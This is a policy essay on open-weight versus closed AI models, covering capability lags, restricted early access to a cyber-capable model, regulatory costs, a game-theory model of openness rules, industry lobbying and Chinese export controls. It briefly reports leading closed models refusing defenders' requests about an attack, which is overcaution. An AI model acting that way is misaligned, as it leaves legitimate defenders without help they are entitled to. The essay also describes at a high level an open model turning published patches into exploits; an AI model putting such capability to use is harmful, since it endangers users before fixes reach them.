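If open developers depend on distillation, keeping a closed model from the public also delays its open equivalent, because those developers cannot train on its answers. They can still learn from published research and from knowing what is possible. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and others work out what it did and reproduce it.

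In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for hacking than the four months Epoch had found for general ability. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview that April may have contributed to the longer lag. Other possible causes are an unusually large jump in closed models' hacking ability that spring and at least one open developer's later decision to limit its own model's hacking skills. The two figures also cover different models and periods.

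Closed developers may also have abilities for months before the public sees them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, Fable 5 followed 114 days later. An open developer that does not need the closed model's answers keeps working during such a delay. In that case, holding a model back gives the closed developer and its chosen partners more time with it, but gives customers less time with it before an unrestricted model arrives.

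Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for tighter controls on advanced chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. Both measures could lengthen the lag, and would also protect Anthropic from competitors. Chip controls have the advantage of also affecting developers that do not distil.

### What defenders can do in the meantime

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. CEPS names Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among them, joined later by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The public got Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, in June. This gave the first partners a head start of about two months over ordinary customers, and longer over people waiting for an unrestricted equivalent. GLM-5.2, the best open model that June, scored 21.4% on the exploit test that CAISI used, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

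A software company with early access can search its own code for flaws, fix them and send the fixes to users, which is often the slowest step. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment with Firefox, whose developers make fixes visible in the source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. A defender who finds a flaw with a restricted model may have much less time than the capability lag suggests, because a weaker open model can exploit the flaw once the fix is public.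 Companies can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

Early access helps defenders only if the model does not refuse their requests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the leading American closed models refused to process data about the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more, though Papadatos considers this overstated. The incident does show that defenders may need a version with fewer restrictions, and that open models can help when they cannot get one.

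Project Glasswing began with large companies. ENISA spent weeks asking Anthropic for access. CEPS objects that early access helps little if it goes only to organisations that could already afford good security. Others benefit indirectly, since a fix from Apple protects everyone who installs it, but Apple has no reason to examine the specialised software that a hospital or water company buys from a small supplier. Those organisations can follow the advice AISI repeats from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to get basic security right and use AI tools for defence, but they have to do it without the restricted model.

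A government could decide in advance which suppliers and public agencies get early access, and pay for the staff they need to use it. Delays in granting access matter more as the lag shrinks. In the example above, an agency that spent four weeks asking for access would lose about an eighth of its head start with a 180-day lag, and almost a quarter with a 90-day lag.

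## Costs and advantages for competing developers

Early access to a restricted model gives the chosen companies an advantage over the rest. Other rules also help some developers at the expense of others. They can raise a developer's costs, delay its product, take away data or features, expose it to lawsuits, or give it an official approval that its competitors lack. Some of these effects favour open developers and some favour closed ones.

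### Who bears the costs

Closed providers usually pay for more continuing duties. The EU excuses most open-source developers from writing technical documentation and appointing a representative, and a developer that cannot monitor its users does not have to fund a monitoring team. Testing before release can cost open developers more, because they should also test altered versions of their models. When OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, it assumed an adversary with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. Matching that effort would be expensive for a small laboratory.

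A developer's size often affects its compliance burden more than whether its models are open. Duties that cost $2 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. That estimate covered finished products and came before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models.

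If open models are exempt from review, the delay it causes mainly hurts closed developers. Suppose a closed developer earns a margin of $400 million a month until an open model matches its own, and $50 million a month after that. An open competitor will catch up three months after the closed model is ready. A one-month review leaves the closed developer two months at the higher margin instead of three, which costs it $400 million. If the competitor has to distil the closed model first, the review delays both companies and the closed developer loses much less.

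Unpredictable delays are harder to plan for. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the same month Commerce had Fable 5 switched off.

Closed and open developers can both lose data and features. Fan and colleagues' small models lost very little general ability when their training respected opt-outs, and the duty to respect them is the same for all developers. Safety measures affect the two groups differently. A closed provider's filters also block some harmless requests, which leads customers such as security researchers to use open models instead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work as legitimate professional uses of open models. An open developer can remove dangerous knowledge from its training data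 instead of using filters, but this makes the model less capable for all users.

Lawsuits are a greater threat to companies with money, most of which are closed providers. A royalty on revenue would also fall mainly on closed providers. But a closed provider can promise to cover its customers' legal losses, whereas a company that downloads free weights usually has no one to cover its losses. The White House once considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to an Axios report quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Few hosts could give such a guarantee for weights they had not trained, so the rule would have helped American developers, both open and closed.

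Official approval could help the companies that a rule burdens. A bank that has to justify its choice of model to its regulator may pay more for one that the government has tested. If the review does not cover open models, their developers cannot get that approval even if they are willing to pay for the tests.

American developers of open models may be in the weakest position. They have to obey state disclosure laws that are hard to enforce against the Chinese laboratories they compete with for customers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the spread of Chinese models among American firms is displacing American open-model developers (CNAS, 2026). An exemption for all open models would spare American developers some costs but would not make their models better or cheaper than Chinese models such as Kimi or Qwen.

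### A formal model of the decision to open

The EU's exemption gives developers an incentive to publish their models. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use game theory to study when such an incentive would change a developer's decision. The two players in their game are a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist that fine-tunes it for a particular field.

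Before the game starts, a regulator announces how open a model must be to qualify for an exemption, and a penalty for models that fall short. The penalty represents the cost of the duties that an exempt developer avoids. The players then move in order:

1. They bargain over how to divide the revenue from the finished product.
2. The developer chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open).
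3. The specialist decides how much to improve it.

Write *w* for openness, *A* for the model's performance at the start and *B* for its performance after fine-tuning. Revenue equals *B*. The developer's bargained share is *s*, its gain in reputation from openness is *r*, the cost of running the model is *c* and the penalty is *p*. The payoffs are:

- Developer: *B* × [*s*(1 − *w*) + *rw*] − *Aw* − *cB*(1 − *w*) − *p*, with *p* charged only if *w* is below the threshold
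- Specialist: *B* × [1 − *s*(1 − *w*)] − (*B* − *A*)²/*w* − *cBw*

A developer that opens more of its model loses sales, because it can charge only for the part it keeps closed. It also has to pay for documentation and a safe release (*Aw*). In return, it gains some reputation and passes the cost of running the model to the specialist, for whom a more open model is cheaper to improve.

Qiu and colleagues give an example with a weak model, in which *A* = 0.1, *r* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.05. The regulator sets the threshold at 0.6 and the penalty at 0.05.

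| | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | About 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's bargained share | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Performance after fine-tuning | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Under the rule, the developer receives 0.107, which is 39% of the revenue (0.97 × 0.4), and gains reputation worth 0.016. It pays 0.060 to release the model and 0.005 to run it, leaving about 0.058. If it kept the model almost closed with the same bargained share, it would earn 0.092, which the penalty of 0.050 would reduce to 0.042. A penalty below about 0.035 would therefore not have persuaded it to open the model. The paper's general formula puts this threshold at about 0.2 because it assumes that the specialist improves the model equally whether it is open or closed.

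Both players gain in this example because the rule changes their bargain. If the developer's share of revenue stayed at 0.53, the developer would still open the model to avoid the penalty, but its payoff would fall to 0.023, less than half of what it earned without the rule, while the specialist's would rise to 0.162. This outcome may be closer to real open releases, because someone who downloads weights under the Apache 2.0 licence does not negotiate a revenue share with the developer.

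Qiu and colleagues find that when the model is stronger, the rule can benefit the specialist only at the developer's expense, since the developer could have sold the model successfully without any fine-tuning. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so the rule costs money without making anything more open. If the threshold and penalty are both too high, the developer may not release the model at all. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust these rules as models improve.

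The game has only one developer, so it leaves out competition, including from foreign developers that ignore the penalty. It also leaves out harm from misuse. These omissions make it more useful for judging a documentation exemption than for deciding whether dangerous models should be open.

Qiu and colleagues cite related work by Xu and colleagues in which partial openness leads the first specialists to hold back their improvements to outcompete later ones, leaving even consumers worse off than with a closed model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, three of Qiu's co-authors, found that a weak safety standard imposed only on specialists can make the final product less safe, because the original developer can do less and leave the specialist to reach the minimum. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialist can improve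 safety and leave both better off. These findings support giving open developers duties before release even when downstream companies have duties of their own.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Companies took public positions on open weights after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and reports spread that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. On 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the letter against premature restrictions. The group argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. It said open weights also keep customers from depending on one supplier and increase competition in chips, cloud computing and applications. It argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more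 access to computing.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported the first 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI or Google. Both joined over the weekend. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position. Amazon, which later released Ergo, also appears on the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign.

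Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips, which every additional model needs. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so companies running open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wants cheaper models that it can customise. Its president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models could put pressure on prices.

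This explanation works less well for OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that could dictate which models companies offer. Google also rents out computing power and publishes smaller open models, so it can earn money from both open and closed models.

Dario Amodei answered the letter for Anthropic on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, arguing that in biology a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Anthropic supports compulsory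 tests and wants them to settle such questions, but would exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and universities.

Critics suspected that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has long warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep others out. Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but says restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, possibly at a trillion-dollar valuation.

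Even the same test could burden open developers more than closed ones, because only a closed provider could rely on filters and identity checks to pass. This competitive disadvantage would reflect a real difference in risk, so it does not prove that Anthropic designed the proposal to hurt its competitors.

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. The companies' motives are a reason to want independent evidence, particularly on whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply included enough such evidence to settle that question.

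### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development by discouraging companies from investing in it. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes his warning that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism", by which he meant that the state would eventually provide AI as a public good.

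Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, explains in Interconnects the economic argument that strong open models force closed laboratories to accept lower margins, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect the laboratories to be worth less, so they invest less.

Ball's conclusion depends both on how long a closed model stays ahead and on how many customers leave once an open model catches up. Suppose the closed developer in the earlier example spent $2 billion developing its model and sells it for a year. If an open model catches up after six months, the developer earns $2.7 billion. If an open model catches up after three months, the developer earns $1.65 billion and loses money on the model. But if the developer could still earn $100 million a month after that, instead of $50 million, it would earn $2.1 billion and recover its costs.

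Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones. The R Street Institute puts GLM-5.2 at about a fifth of the price of leading American models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 outranked Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking at roughly 40% lower cost. Open models do not push prices to zero, however, because every answer costs money to generate, whether the model is Kimi or Fable (Stratechery, *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*).

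Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, which generally favours light regulation, replied to Ball in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He argues that private companies can supply free goods without the state taking over. Linux, a free operating system, became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from products built on it. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's case. Free alternatives are little threat if customers value the best models enough to keep paying for them, and customers who do switch have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price.

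Stout's answer to the fear of "communism" is convincing, but his answer on investment is weaker. Even if customers value the best model highly, they may pay for it for only three months, which may not be long enough to recover its cost. Linux developers also did not have to raise billions of dollars for each new version.

Some American officials compare the release of free Chinese models to dumping, in which a foreign company sells below cost to damage its competitors. Stout replies that companies usually dump so they can raise prices later, which would be difficult after giving the weights away. He thinks closed laboratories should improve their security to deal with unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs without permission. By Anthropic's count, three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about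 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout argues that restricting open models would protect closed laboratories from the consequences of their own weak security.

Lambert accepts that open weights reduce frontier investment but considers this good for society, because slower progress gives people more time to deal with new abilities and cheaper models spread the benefits beyond a few companies. He does not expect the reduced investment to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Someone who fears that a rival country will overtake the United States would judge the slowdown differently.

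### Does an exemption help open models or closed ones?

When the White House left open models out of its review in August, some people expected open developers to gain because they would face fewer obstacles, while others expected customers to prefer closed models that the government had approved (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

Qiu and colleagues' game can represent rules that either hurt or help closed developers. The penalty is the loss a closed developer takes because it is not exempt from the rules. If government approval attracts customers who are worth more than the review costs, the penalty becomes a reward for staying closed.

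The shutdown of Fable 5 in June offers some evidence for the first prediction. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three launches that followed, all of which they consider responses to the American order. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. The order may have influenced the timing and advertising, but the developers could hardly have trained competitive models in a day or two. The order also made closed models look unreliable, which gives open models a different advantage from being exempt from a test.

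Price and the wish for control would have attracted customers to Chinese models even if every model had faced the same review. Companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and K3 came out weeks before the exemption.

Closed providers still had most of the American business market for AI through APIs. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' API use in working products. The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter, and presents this concentration as a reason to support open models. The figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, so it understates the use of open weights. Even so, the 88% share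 is hard to reconcile with a claim that most business had already moved to open models.

The second prediction has less evidence. Nolan reports fears that official review would steer customers to closed models, but gives no example of a customer choosing one for that reason. The framework's secrecy probably limited the effect, since buyers could not check what the tests required. The government could influence buyers more with a public warning. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered one about Chinese laboratories in 2025, according to the Axios report that Lambert quotes. A bank might follow such a warning even if using the models remained legal.

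Both predictions may be right for different customers. A start-up with little money will probably choose on price, while a hospital or defence contractor may care more about approval. Researchers could test this by comparing how the two groups' spending changes after an exemption. The August exemption is a poor test because officials were reportedly planning to include open models within days.

Smaller laboratories objected to both the process and its likely effects. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended. Some developers of open models did not know whether they could submit a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If the government published its criteria and let open developers volunteer for review, it would remove much of the advantage that large companies gained from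 attending the briefing.

### Why developers move between open and closed release

Rules are only one influence on whether a developer publishes its weights. In Qiu and colleagues' game, developers tend to close their models as performance improves, because a strong model earns more from paying customers. Alibaba followed this pattern for years by publishing smaller Qwen models and selling access to the largest. The May 2026 blog post *Open weights are quietly closing up* questioned whether the public could keep relying on competitive open models.

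Two months later, developers' plans no longer fit a simple rule that strong models stay closed. Moonshot announced that it would publish K3, and Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Meta, which had moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark 1.1, planned to publish the next version.

A shortage of computing power helps explain why some developers publish their models' weights. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it could not meet demand. Publishing the weights let other companies serve customers that Moonshot could not. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories originally released their models openly to win users, attention and feedback, especially in California. A laboratory that later has enough chips and paying customers may no longer need to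 release its best model openly.

Regulation can also encourage openness by accident. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights an "escape hatch" and predicted that it would draw countries with limited access to American technology towards open-source development.

Beijing could push Chinese developers away from open release. In July its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited in CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The options included forbidding public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source but also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

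Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a compromise in which developers could freely publish basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Foreign users would still receive free models, but perhaps not the best ones.

### Countries that rely on other countries' models

China's draft export controls of October made the risk of losing access to Chinese open-weight models more concrete. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS, treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. The column predicts that a cutoff would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions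 even more than China's own AI industry.

A cutoff would take effect more slowly than the American order against Fable 5, because downloaded copies would keep working. A university in Brazil that used Kimi K3 would lose access to later models and the developer's corrections, so it would fall further behind as models elsewhere improved.

Lawfare compares China's open models with the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison is imperfect, because copying a model to another company's servers is much easier than replacing a national phone network. It applies better when a government adopts the model along with Chinese chips, cloud services and engineers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to study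 how people deploy these models before acting.

Building on a foreign model gives a country only partial independence. Rio de Janeiro controls its own version of Qwen, but without Alibaba's next release, the city would have to improve the old weights itself or switch to another base model. Sridharan (2026) argues in *What Silicon Valley's Open-Weight AI Push Means for India* that India should keep developing its own language models even while American companies promote open ones. Switzerland developed its own model, Apertus, which it can retrain without anyone's permission, but Apertus is well behind the best Chinese models. A country that cannot afford to train its own could keep copies of models from several suppliers and pay local engineers to maintain them. It would still have to test each model, because the original developer may be unwilling to help when something goes wrong.
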